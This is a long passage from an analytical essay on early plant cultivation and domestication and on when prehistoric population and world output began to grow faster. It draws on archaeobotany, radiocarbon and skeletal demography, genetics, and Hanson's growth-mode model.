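Other researchers questioned whether such a model can reliably show how early people managed plants, and *Reply to* (2023) defended it. Even if the model works perfectly, it distinguishes tilled soil from untilled soil, not cultivation from gathering. People could have cultivated cereals without tilling, by scattering seed on unbroken ground or keeping grazing animals off a good stand, and Whitlam and colleagues consider both plausible. The weeds are therefore good evidence that regular tillage came late, but much weaker evidence of when people began to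 look after cereals.

### A trial that seems to have led nowhere

For cultivation that people tried and dropped, the usual example is Ohalo II, the 23,000-year-old camp on the Sea of Galilee. The lake covered it soon after people left, and some 150,000 seeds and fruits survived in the mud. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* rests its case for small-scale sowing on several finds:

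- More than 15,700 seeds came from 13 species that are weeds today. Three-quarters of them were corn cleavers, which rarely grow outside fields in the Levant.
- Of 320 pieces of barley ear, 36% had rough, domestic-type scars, as did 25% of 148 pieces of wheat ear. Archaeobotanists usually take anything above 10% as a sign of domestication.
- Flint blades had a polish like that left by cutting half-ripe cereals, and one of them had been set in a handle.

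The excavators don't claim that the cereals were domesticated, and they considered the alternative that people had gathered everything from the wild. The doubt that Weide, Hodgson and Leschner raised applies only partly to these weeds, because the waterlogged seeds were preserved well enough to be identified to species. A camp that people lived in all year would also have had trampled ground and rubbish heaps, where such plants thrive without any sowing, and four of the 13 weed species are typical of dumps.

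The torn scars are harder to explain away. Cutting ears while they are green might tear the joints, and an earlier study of el-Hemmeh explained the torn scars on its wild barley this way. But field trials in Israel found that green ears left to dry come apart cleanly, so this works for Ohalo only if people there threshed the ears before they dried. Half-shattering ears could account for the torn scars on the wheat but not on the barley, which had a higher share of them.

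If sowing did produce those scars, selection at Ohalo must have been rapid, as the excavators suggest. But the change didn't last. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes people cutting wild cereals 9,000 years later, in the Natufian period, when archaeologists see no indication of cultivation. Allaby and colleagues also place Ohalo's cereals on a separate line from the later crops and think that line was probably a dead end. There are hardly any plant remains from the millennia just after Ohalo, so we can't tell whether people abandoned sowing within a generation or kept it up somewhere for a thousand years.

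Dead ends may have been common later too. Allaby and colleagues find two lines of barley in the southern Levant, one linked to Netiv Hagdud, an early village in the Jordan Valley, and the other to Zahrat adh-Dhra' 2 in Jordan. Only the second seems to have continued. This is an inference from joining up percentages, which is less direct evidence than an abandoned field would be.

### Tending camas for four thousand years

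Camas is a plant of northwestern North America with an edible bulb. Indigenous peoples roasted the bulbs in earth ovens for a day or more and counted them among their most important plant foods. Carney, Tushingham and colleagues studied 110 charred bulbs from five sites in the Pend Oreille Valley, in Washington State, in *Harvesting strategies as evidence for 4000 years of camas (Camassia quamash) management* (2021).

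To estimate how old each bulb was when it was dug up, the researchers counted its layers, which increase with age. Size turned out to be a poor guide. They checked the method by charring modern bulbs of known age in a furnace. Plants mature at four or five years, and mature bulbs generally had four or more layers.

People switched back and forth between digging up bulbs of all ages and taking mostly mature ones. They took all ages between 4,000 and 3,500 years ago, mostly mature bulbs for the next five centuries, and all ages again between 2,500 and 2,000 years ago. After that they took mostly mature bulbs, then all ages, and from 1,000 years ago mostly mature bulbs again. Carney and colleagues infer that during the selective periods people left the young bulbs or replanted them, as harvesters did in historical times. They found little connection between the switches and climate. The sample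 is small, though, and the bulbs for 2,000 to 1,500 years ago all come from a single oven, so one of the switches may reflect a single meal.

The bulbs did not get larger, and the plants did not mature sooner. Yet the American plant breeder Luther Burbank noticeably enlarged camas bulbs in two generations. As with wheat, a breeder could quickly produce a change that generations of harvesters had not.

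The plant's biology and the way people harvested it explain some of this. Four thousand years is only 800 to 1,000 generations of camas, against 4,000 for an annual cereal. Historical accounts also describe people digging the bulbs after flowering and putting the seed capsules back in the ground. Plants with large and small bulbs would both have left offspring, so there would have been little selection for bulb size. Carney and colleagues conclude that the valley's people were not on the way to agriculture. They had a workable system that they adjusted from time to time, and it lasted until Europeans arrived.

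### How common were mixed economies?

Camas could be an exception. *Let's go fishing* (Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues, 2021) looked for mixed economies among 1,290 societies in the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of pre-industrial peoples that estimates how much each society depended on gathering, hunting, fishing, herding and crops. The paper classed an economy as mixed if its living was spread widely enough across these activities, as measured by information entropy, which is high when the shares are even and low when one activity dominates. About a quarter of the societies were mixed, and all the mixed types included fishing.

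The quarter that fall in between are too many to fit an older view, which held that people would end up as either foragers or farmers, with few stable positions between the two. *Let's go fishing* also lists archaeological cases, such as the Jomon of Japan, who hunted, fished and gathered while tending trees and growing some plants.

The Atlas is a poor guide to how often this happened in prehistory. Two-thirds of its entries describe societies between 1900 and 1950, and only 3% describe any before 1800. By then farming had been spreading for ten thousand years. Some recent foragers mixed their economies by trading with farmers, which was impossible before farming existed. The Agta of the Philippines, for example, exchanged meat for rice.

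The count also gives a band of a few hundred people the same weight as a nation of millions. If mixed economies were typically small, they could make up a quarter of societies but a tiny fraction of humanity. The fraction of humanity is the relevant figure for an argument about world population and output.

### *The Dawn of Everything*

The best-known argument against a one-way move to farming is *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. They point out that experiments suggest people could have domesticated wheat in a short time, yet it took roughly 3,000 years. They think the difference shows that people were avoiding dependence on farming. On their account, early cultivators sowed on land that floods had just watered and cleared, which saved them most of the labour, and went on hunting, gathering and trading. They call this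 an "ecology of freedom", meaning that people could move in and out of farming without committing themselves to it.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that the book's claims often go further than the studies it cites, though his main examples were early towns and cities, not farming. The historian Walter Scheidel argued that Graeber and Wengrow play down ecology, population and other material pressures. Without those pressures, it is hard to explain why farming and states ended up almost everywhere.

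They infer from the slow domestication of early cereals that people chose not to commit to farming, but this is doubtful. Wild pollen and fallow years would have slowed domestication even if everyone had been keen to farm. People in 9000 BCE also could not have turned down a way of life that nobody had yet lived. The weed evidence fits their picture of low-effort cultivation fairly well, but it is equally consistent with people having had no reason to dig.

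The argument is stronger where people knew what they were giving up. Graeber and Wengrow point to Neolithic Britain, where descendants of cereal farmers seem to have gone back to gathering hazelnuts around 3300 BCE while keeping their cattle and pigs. Archaeologists dispute how complete the change was, especially in Scotland, and the population seems to have fallen around the same time, so it may not have been a free choice. Still, the case shows that people could stop growing cereals after centuries of doing so.

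### What did become one-way

Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, accept that some communities relied on wild or half-domesticated crops for long periods, and that such arrangements could be stable end points. But they treat domestication itself as directional, partly because they date a domestication episode from the first period in which a trait increases steadily, which by definition excludes any earlier fluctuation.

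But there is also good reason to expect the last stage to be one-way. Once every plant in a crop is non-shattering, a fallow year or a careless harvest can't bring the wild type back, because selection has no shattering plants left to favour. New ones have to come from outside, through wild pollen, wild seed or weeds. When farmers carried their crops beyond the range of the wild cereals, they cut off most of that supply. In the formula for restocking, the balance moves to 100% non-shattering as *m* falls to zero, however weak selection is. Rice was more exposed to reversal, because its weedy relatives could live in the same paddies.

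At Chogha Golan, a village in the foothills of the Zagros Mountains in Iran, people harvested wild barley for almost 2,000 years without non-shattering ears taking over, according to *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*. It isn't clear that they ever sowed the barley. About 9,800 years ago, domesticated emmer came to dominate the cereals, and every kind of wild grass became less common in the remains. Someone looking at the village after its first 1,500 years would have seen no sign of a trend towards farming.

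The start of farming didn't mean that people stopped eating wild plants. Wallace, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Re-analysis of archaeobotanical remains from pre- and early agricultural sites*, found no evidence that the range of wild plant foods narrowed as farming began in southwest Asia. People could still have eaten smaller amounts of wild plants while eating as many kinds as before.

*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the transition as a series of small steps, each giving people a little more control over their food. The paper acknowledges that the specific steps it proposes may be wrong. The use of camas in the Pend Oreille Valley is a problem for the idea that each step leads to the next, since people there took several of the steps and went no further.

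Population density probably made it hard to return to foraging. By Childe's estimates, farmers could live many times more densely than foragers, and even a tenfold difference means that a farming district couldn't return to foraging unless most of its people left or died. People and cereals thus came to depend on each other, since the cereals couldn't sow themselves and the villages were too large to live without them. An early village of a few hundred people could still go back to foraging. If the communities that kept farming grew faster or spread further than those that gave it up, farmers would have filled the region even though many villages had gone back and forth.

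## When did population start to grow faster?

An argument from economic history depends on when world population, and with it output, began to grow faster. The standard tables put this soon after 5000 BCE, but their early figures come from a few lines of informed guesswork. Cemeteries, radiocarbon dates and genes provide other kinds of evidence, though none is a direct count of people.

### Where the world figures come from

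Growth economists have long worked from a table in Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For example, Jones (1999) reused its population figures in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* Kremer was testing a theory that more people means more inventors and so faster growth. His rows for the early farming period are below, with doubling times calculated from his growth rates.

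| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 2,060 years |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.069% | 1,000 years |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 0.066% | 1,060 years |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | 0.062% | 1,130 years |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139% | 500 years |

On these numbers, the world gained only a million people in the five thousand years after 10,000 BCE. The growth rate then rose more than sevenfold, and doubled again after 4000 BCE. By 5000 BCE, non-shattering cereals had been the norm in southwest Asia for more than a thousand years. Kremer's summary doesn't show this delay because it averages growth from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, which gives 0.037% a year, against less than 0.00073% before 10,000 BCE.

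Kremer took the figures from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones had no population counts to start from either. To estimate the population in 10,000 BCE, they began with gorillas, which live at about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat as well as plants, and most of the energy is lost at each step up the food chain, so McEvedy and Jones assumed a tenth of that density. They applied it to the quarter of the warmer Old World that they thought habitable and got 1.7 million people. Humans later doubled their territory by moving into the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved, which brought the estimate close to 4 million. The assumed density agrees with that of Aboriginal Australians, so the estimate depends less on the gorilla comparison than it seems to.

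The figures after 5000 BCE come from one paragraph of the atlas. McEvedy and Jones thought that until then fields covered too little ground to affect the world total. By their own estimate ("according to us"), population then grew by nearly 50% in one millennium and roughly 100% in each of the next three. Kremer's table restates those doublings as a steady annual growth rate of 0.06% to 0.07%. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objects that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately rest on this single speculative paragraph.

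McEvedy and Jones wrote that nobody could test the hypotheses of historical demographers, and that for the earliest periods they were talking about orders of magnitude. The three earlier estimates they cite for 10,000 BCE range from 1 million to 10 million, and when growth sped up depends on which estimate is used. If there were 1 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE, growth averaged 0.032% a year, about the same as in the next millennium, and the break at 5000 BCE disappears. If there were 10 million, the population halved by 5000 BCE, while people were domesticating cereals.

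Other series agree, but that adds little support. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six of them and found that HYDE, the one he judged most accurate, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones, who had relied heavily on estimates from decades earlier. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, also noticed the agreement and warned that it doesn't mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same". The exception he found was a 1986 estimate by Blaxter of some 40 million people around 5000 BCE, about eight times as many as in the other series. If Blaxter was right, growth was fast before 5000 BCE, at about 0.046% a year, and then nearly stopped for four thousand years.

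Kremer accepted that the early estimates could have large proportional errors, but argued that the absolute error in the growth rate must be tiny because growth itself was tiny. That is a reasonable defence of a regression over the whole of history, but it doesn't help us judge whether growth rose sevenfold around 5000 BCE, because a sevenfold rise is a proportional change.

De Long estimated gross world product by multiplying Kremer's population figures by income per head, for which estimates began only in 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and De Long used this relationship to estimate prehistoric incomes from population growth. This gives $103 per head in 5000 BCE and $127 in 1000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. Between those dates, world output rises from $0.51 billion to $6.35 billion, about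 twelvefold, while population rises tenfold. Output grows faster than population only because De Long assumed that faster population growth means higher income. He also offered a version with income fixed at $115 before 1500, in which output grows at the same rate as Kremer's population.

### What cemeteries say about births

The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used skeletons to look for when population growth sped up. When women have more children, young people make up a larger share of the population, and so of its dead. Bocquet-Appel's measure, the juvenility index, is the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 as a share of all those aged 5 or over. It leaves out younger children because their bones survive poorly. A rise in the index mainly reflects more births.

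According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, Bocquet-Appel compared 200 cemeteries and found that fertility rose fairly abruptly after people in the Northern Hemisphere took up farming. In the Levant, it rose from an estimated 4.5 births per woman to 10. He called this change the Neolithic Demographic Transition. Settled mothers could wean children earlier onto cereal porridge, which would have shortened the gap between births.

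Population growth depends on deaths as well as births, and we can't tell from cemeteries whether deaths rose too. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) calculate in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* that if people survived as well as modern hunter-gatherers do, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year. An extra 0.04 births per woman, a 1% increase, would double that rate. With 10 births per woman, the population would grow by more than 3% a year and double about every twenty years. No Neolithic population can have kept that up for long, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births. Even if fertility did rise a lot, the growth rate could have risen a lot, a little, or not at all after the first few centuries.

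### Counting dates instead of people

Archaeologists most often estimate prehistoric population change from radiocarbon dates. A date on a charred seed or a bone shows that somebody was probably at that place at about that time, and twice as many people should leave about twice as much material to date. Archaeologists collect the dates for a region, convert each one into a spread of likely calendar years, and add the spreads together. The height of the resulting curve represents relative population, so it can show that the population doubled but not whether it grew from 10,000 to 20,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

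The raw sum would be misleading because archaeologists dig and date some sites far more than others, so researchers thin the data first. *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses*, a study of Atlantic Iberia, began with 371 dates from 62 sites. It removed dates with errors above 200 years or no clear link to people, and kept one date for each thirty-year phase of a site, which left 284 dates.

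Old material also decays. Zahid and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula, under which a constant population would leave about 2.4 times as much datable material from 6,000 years ago as from 13,000 years ago. Over that interval, the correction lowers the estimated yearly growth rate by about 0.012 percentage points. That is more than a quarter of their final estimate of 0.04%, though they say the correction makes little difference to their results.

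The third problem is that the calibration curve is uneven, so dates bunch together in some centuries and produce spikes that don't reflect a larger population. To find false spikes, Zahid and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial sets of dates from a smoothly growing population and ran them through the same procedure. Several of the sharpest peaks in the real record, including ones about 9,500 and 12,700 years ago, fell where the artificial curves were also erratic.

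None of these corrections accounts for a change in how people live. Villagers with houses, hearths and storage pits probably leave more charcoal per head than foragers who move camp, and their sites are easier to find. If farmers leave twice as many dates per person and a region takes 300 years to switch to farming, the curve would show growth of about 0.23% a year even with no change in population. That is nearly six times the long-run rate that Zahid and colleagues measured. Paul Christiano raised this objection in a discussion of Garfinkel's work and said he expected not to trust radiocarbon dates for periods when people were changing their way of life. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that the dates are nearly useless for distinguishing steady acceleration from sudden jumps.

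Comparing the curves with skeletons partly answers the objection. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* lined up cemetery data and dates by the number of years since farming reached each area, and both showed a rise after it arrived. But the cemetery estimates have wide margins of error. Their dip about 1,200 years after farming began could be chance, whereas the dates show a statistically significant collapse.

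### Booms and collapses in Europe

Farming reached southeastern Europe about 8,500 years ago, and researchers had usually assumed that population then grew steadily. Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* by comparing about 8,000 radiocarbon dates with simulations of steady growth. Science News' *Ancient farming populations went boom, then bust* reported that 10 of the 12 regions, from southern France to Scotland and Scandinavia, had large rises, large falls or both. There were booms about 7,500 and 6,000 years ago, and according to Archaeology magazine, the declines that followed were as large as 30 to 60%.

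Later work has found much the same pattern. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* used 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Its population curve rises from 8,100 years ago to a peak about 7,500 years ago, then falls for roughly a thousand years. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* also uses counts of settlements and houses, which don't depend on adding up radiocarbon dates. It reports that in most regions population boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years. Population still rose overall into the Bronze Age.

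Researchers disagree about what caused these swings. Shennan and colleagues found no link to known climate changes, and Sean Downey, one of the team, suggested that farming had partly used up local resources. But *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) connects the swings to climate. It estimates that regional growth was mostly below 0.5% a year. At 0.5% a year, a population would grow nearly 150-fold in a thousand years. A region could therefore grow many times faster than the world average for a few centuries, provided that the growth stopped or reversed soon afterwards.

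These collapses make the growth rate hard to define. In most of Europe, the rate jumped over the three centuries after farming arrived, but the jump is much smaller when measured over three thousand years, because the falls in population cancel much of the rises.

### Did foragers grow just as fast?

Zahid and colleagues took 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and fitted a constant growth rate to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago. They estimated that the population grew 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. The population of European farmers, estimated from the dates of Shennan and colleagues, had grown at about the same rate, and so had the population of Australia. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming hadn't raised long-run growth, and that the global climate or human biology had determined the rate.

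The result seriously challenges the first step of the historical argument, but it supports less than it seems to. Part of the agreement comes from a global series that Zahid and colleagues counted as an independent check because it doesn't use radiocarbon. That series is an edition of HYDE, which is based largely on the guesses of McEvedy and Jones. Its growth rate is also an average over ten thousand years, like Kremer's 0.037%, so it can't show when growth changed.

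Wyoming and Colorado are also a special case. Foragers had only recently settled the Americas and still had new land to fill, and the climate was warming as the ice age ended, so their population could grow for a long time. The curve for the two states levels off about 6,000 years ago and later falls. The curve for North America as a whole doesn't, so migration may explain some of the leveling off and decline. Equal growth rates over a few millennia don't show that foragers could have reached the densities that farmers eventually did.

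The comparison also raises the possibility that growth sped up at the end of the ice age, before farming. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the population had always grown at 0.04% a year, the billion people alive in 1800 would have descended from only a few people 50,000 years ago. Archaeology and genetics indicate that the population was small then, but not that small, so growth must have been slower for much of the time before 13,000 years ago. If forager populations were already growing at 0.04% by then, the warmer climate explains the acceleration better than crops do.

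Eastern North America fits this ordering. According to *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*, the region's population roughly doubled between 6,900 and 5,200 years ago, with strong growth from about 6,400 to 5,500 years ago, just before the first local domestication. Growth may have pushed people towards tending plants, the reverse of what Childe supposed.

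### What genes can add

Genetic studies estimate past population from the DNA of living people, mostly mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child without being reshuffled. When a population expands, many lineages branch off at about the same time, and geneticists date the branching by counting the mutations since. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011), whom Newberry quotes, concluded that farming increased population growth fivefold compared with earlier hunter-gatherer expansions.

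*Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2011) found an earlier start, dating the main expansion in East Asia to before farming. *An earlier revolution* notes that several studies of the ancestors of food producers reached the same surprising result, but also that dating from mitochondrial DNA is difficult. For Europe, *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe* (Fu, Rudan and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,151 genomes. It first used ancient skeletons to decide which lineages had belonged to foragers and which to farmers, then found a Neolithic expansion.

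The two kinds of result do not quite contradict each other. Growth could have begun before farming and then sped up with it, and the fivefold figure compares growth rates, not starting dates. But an error in the assumed mutation rate shifts every genetic date, and geneticists measure the effective population, roughly the number of people whose descendants survived, which can change even if the number alive does not. The genetic evidence favours faster growth at some point in roughly the last fifteen thousand years, but it is a poor guide to which millennium.

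### Villages, millet and people in northern China

Northern China best shows how far apart in time the parts of the transition could be. *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* (Shelach-Lavi, Teng and colleagues, 2019) reports excavations at two sites in the northeast, occupied about 400 years apart. The earlier site, from about 5900 BCE, had a single hut some 3.5 metres across, many stone spades, probably for working the soil, and two grains of wild millet. By about 5500 BCE houses were rectangular, and villages of this culture covered about 5 hectares and had up to 40 houses. The later site yielded only sixteen identifiable grains of broomcorn millet, all small and not yet fully domesticated, among many remains of wild fruits and nuts.

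Settled villages therefore formed within a few centuries, while the millet was still changing, and population rose as they formed. Shelach-Lavi and colleagues estimated population from two field surveys by multiplying the density of broken pottery by the area it covered and adjusting for the length of each period. That method probably exaggerates the rise, since settled people make more pots. The villagers' success also depended on an unusually wet period, and their culture declined within a century after that period ended.

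Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller (2024), in *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, date the domestication of millet across northern China to between 8300 and 4300 BCE and place most of the population growth after it. They estimate that domestication and later improvement raised yields by about 1,180% for foxtail millet and 546% for broomcorn, using rice data where they had no measurements for millet. The gains were gradual, with about half the increase in grain width coming after 4000 BCE. Pigs switched to a millet-based diet between about 4500 and 3500 BCE, which suggests that farmers by then had grain or waste to spare.

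Settlements grew on the same timetable. Before 5000 BCE the larger sites were mostly 2 to 3 hectares. The largest reached 15 to 70 hectares around 4000 BCE and hundreds of hectares between 2500 and 2000 BCE. The number of sites rose noticeably between 5000 and 4000 BCE and again after 3000. Radiocarbon dates from part of the Central Plains suggest a more uneven pattern, with growth from 6000 to 5600 BCE, decline from about 5400 to 4400, and rapid growth from 3500 to 3000. The radiocarbon dates and site counts conflict for the centuries just before domestication was complete, so it's safer to say that fast growth was under way by 3500 BCE than to name the century it began.

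Higher yields led to expansion onto new land as well as denser settlement. Stevens and colleagues estimate that 50 people needed 30 to 36 hectares of millet land, including fallow, or about 8 hectares of wet rice. The land within walking distance of a millet village could feed about 2,000 people, and a village that outgrew this limit would have to send some of them away to found another. They think this is why the main millet cultures spread over areas of 120,000 to 430,000 square kilometres, while those of the rice-growing Yangtze covered 14,000 to 65,000. Much of the population growth from millet therefore happened on new land, long after the crop was first domesticated.

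### How long was the lag?

The lag between domestication and faster growth depends on whether people domesticated the crops themselves or received them ready-made.

| Region | Crops | Evidence of faster growth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Non-shattering cereals dominant by 7500–6300 BCE | Higher birth rates after farming began; growth rate unmeasured | Unknown |
| Northern China | Millet domesticated by about 4300 BCE | More sites from 5000–4000 BCE; rapid growth from 3500 BCE | None to about 800 years |
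| Northeast China | Millet still changing about 5500 BCE | Village boom after 5900 BCE; clear regional growth only from 2500 BCE | Boom came first; lasting growth came much later |
| Eastern North America | First domestication after about 3500 BCE | Growth from about 4450 to 3550 BCE | Growth came first |
| Central and northern Europe | Domesticated crops arrived about 5500 and 4000 BCE | Booms soon after, then collapses | A few centuries at most |
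| Kyushu, Japan | Rice farming arrived from the mainland | Growth rate shifted soon after the first rice farming | About 100 years |

The missing entry for southwest Asia matters most, because the region's cereals supply most of the evidence for slow domestication. *Collapse and continuity* has a radiocarbon curve for the northern Fertile Crescent, but it begins only 6,000 years ago, more than 2,000 years after non-shattering ears had become dominant. It shows steady growth, then rapid growth from about 4,700 years ago and a decline from 4,200 years ago. The curve therefore covers the period of early cities and can't show how fast population grew among the first farmers.

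The Kyushu estimate is the most careful in the table. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* fits models in which the growth rate changes at an unknown time, instead of reading a date off a summed curve. It then calculates how probable each time is, allowing for calibration and small samples. But the study covers a short period, so its growth rates aren't comparable with averages over millennia.

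It makes sense that population growth followed farming sooner where farming arrived from outside. Immigrants brought crops that already held their grain and the skills to grow them, so they could start near the yields that people in the original centres had taken millennia to reach. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* notes that the number of radiocarbon dates rises in several Scandinavian regions about 6,000 years ago, when farming arrived. Part of any such rise is due to migration, which increases a region's population but not the world's.

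Garfinkel had another worry about all the short lags. Papers often tie a surge in population to the start of "intensive" agriculture in a region, and he wasn't sure whether researchers defined that start independently of the surge. If they call farming intensive once population takes off, the lag will be short no matter how long people had already been farming. The first remains of rice or wheat are a better starting point because researchers can date them without looking at the population curve.

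Farming reached different places thousands of years apart. Southeastern Europe had it by 6500 BCE, but Britain and southern Scandinavia only by about 4000 BCE. By then, millet farmers in northern China had just finished domesticating their crop, and some early population booms had already ended in collapse. Because the booms did not coincide, world population growth could have sped up over several thousand years even if each region changed within a few generations.

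## What counts as a sharp break in Hanson's model of growth modes?

A change in growth that took several thousand years can look instant on a graph covering two million years. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) presents the best-known model that treats farming as a jump, and the model covers about that span. It divides economic history into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady doubling time. Bostrom quotes these doubling times. The fitted figures below come from the May 2000 version of the paper, which was revised again in October.

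### The data and the first fit

Hanson started from De Long's preferred series for world output, which includes guesswork about population. He dismissed De Long's figures for before 10,000 BCE as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. The resulting series has 54 data points.

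Economists had often used steady exponential growth to describe particular periods, but Hanson knew of nobody who had formally fitted a sequence of such periods to the whole of history. His first attempt was a sum of exponentials, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtake the slower terms and determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

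A sum of four exponential terms fitted Hanson's world product series with an average error of 1.8%, and a sum of three fitted visibly worse. The four terms had doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 860-year term became the largest around 4700 BCE, the 58-year term in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903.

The 58-year term matches no obvious way of producing things. Hanson thought it appeared only because the transition from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of two exponentials allows. He therefore looked for a formula in which the speed of each transition could vary.

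### A formula for fast and slow switches

Economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form to describe how well one input can stand in for another. Hanson used it to combine an old mode, whose output on its own would be *x*, with a new one, whose output would be *y*:

total output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum again. If *a* is very large, total output is just whichever of the two is larger, and the economy switches instantly when the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* falls towards zero, the switch gets slower without limit. (Hanson says that at zero the two growth rates add up. By the formula they average out, but the point about slowness is the same.)

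When *a* is above 1, the modes interfere with each other and together produce less than the sum of what each would produce alone. Hanson thinks this makes sense for hunting and farming, which competed for land and labour. When *a* is below 1, each mode makes the other more productive. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better technology.

Three modes combined in this way fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%.

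| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | CES power *a* for the switch into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 0.094 |

In Hanson's fit, industry overtakes farming only in 2020. He acknowledges that much of today's economy outside farming must then count as part of the old mode, so the labels can't be taken literally. Under his formula, when the two modes are equal, total output is 2^(1/*a*) times what either would produce alone. That is 1.33 times for the switch to farming, but about 1,600 times for the switch to industry. On this fit, nearly all modern output comes from the combination of the two modes rather than from either mode alone.

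### How long each switch took

The formula also gives the length of each switch. Suppose the old mode grows at rate *g* and the new one at a faster rate *h*. The growth rate of total output is then a weighted average of the two:

growth = (1 − *w*)·*g* + *w*·*h*, where *w* = *y*ᵃ / (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)

The weight *w* on the new mode rises from almost 0 to almost 1 along an S-shaped curve, *w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*h* − *g*)*t*)), where *t* is time measured from the date when the modes are equal. The curve has no definite beginning or end, so a common convention is to measure the time *w* takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The exponential term equals 9 at 10% and 1/9 at 90%, so this takes 2 ln 9 / (*a*(*h* − *g*)), or about 4.4 / (*a*(*h* − *g*)).

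For farming, *h* is ln 2 / 909, or 0.076% a year, *g* is tiny, and *a* is 2.4. The growth rate therefore takes about 2,400 years to cover the middle 80% of its change, from about 6060 to 3650 BCE. For industry, *h* is 11% a year and *a* is 0.094, so the middle 80% takes about 430 years, from about 1806 to 2234.

| | Hunting to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2,400 | 430 |
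| Old doubling times | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| New doubling times | 2.7 | 68 |

The switch to industry was sharper in calendar time, taking less than a fifth as long as the switch to farming. But the switch to farming was sharper when measured in doubling times. It took about a hundredth of the hunting economy's doubling time and less than three doubling times of the farming economy. The switch to industry took nearly half of the farming economy's doubling time and 68 doubling times of the industrial economy.

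Hanson's paper calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth, referring to their CES powers. The power *a* determines how long a switch takes, measured in doubling times of the new mode. Because the new mode's growth rate *h* is so much larger than the old mode's rate *g*, *h* − *g* is nearly the same as *h*, and a switch lasts about 6.3/*a* new doubling times. A switch with a power of 2.4 therefore always takes about 2.7 new doubling times, whether the new mode doubles in 900 years or in a week.

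In *Economics Of The Singularity*, his later popular article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson instead called both transitions sudden because each took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. The claim holds for farming on any plausible archaeological dating, since even a 20,000-year transition would be less than a tenth of the foraging economy's 224,000-year doubling time. The claim is weaker for industry, where the transition took 430 years, about half the farming economy's 909-year doubling time.

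If we go back to the four-term sum, the clocks rank the two transitions in the same order, but the transitions' lengths change a great deal. The farming transition takes about 5,500 years, and the industrial transition, which runs through the 58-year term, takes about 265 years. The two formulas have the same number of adjustable parameters, and the CES version reduces the total squared error by only 8.5%. So the data hardly distinguish between a farming transition of 2,400 years and one more than twice as long.

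### Farming before it dominated

The model is consistent with a slow start to farming because its farming term grows at its full rate, doubling every 909 years, long before it is large enough to affect the total. Hanson says that populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before the transition date.

Running the fitted farming term backwards shows how this fits with the dates for cereals in southwest Asia.

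| Date | What was happening | Farming term as a share of hunting term | Change in growth rate completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9700 BCE | Neolithic transition begins | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 7500 BCE | Non-shattering ears start to dominate | 13% | 0.8% |
| 6300 BCE | Non-shattering ears dominant across the region | 33% | 7% |
| 4856 BCE | The two terms are equal | 100% | 50% |
| 3650 BCE | Farming well ahead | 250% | 90% |

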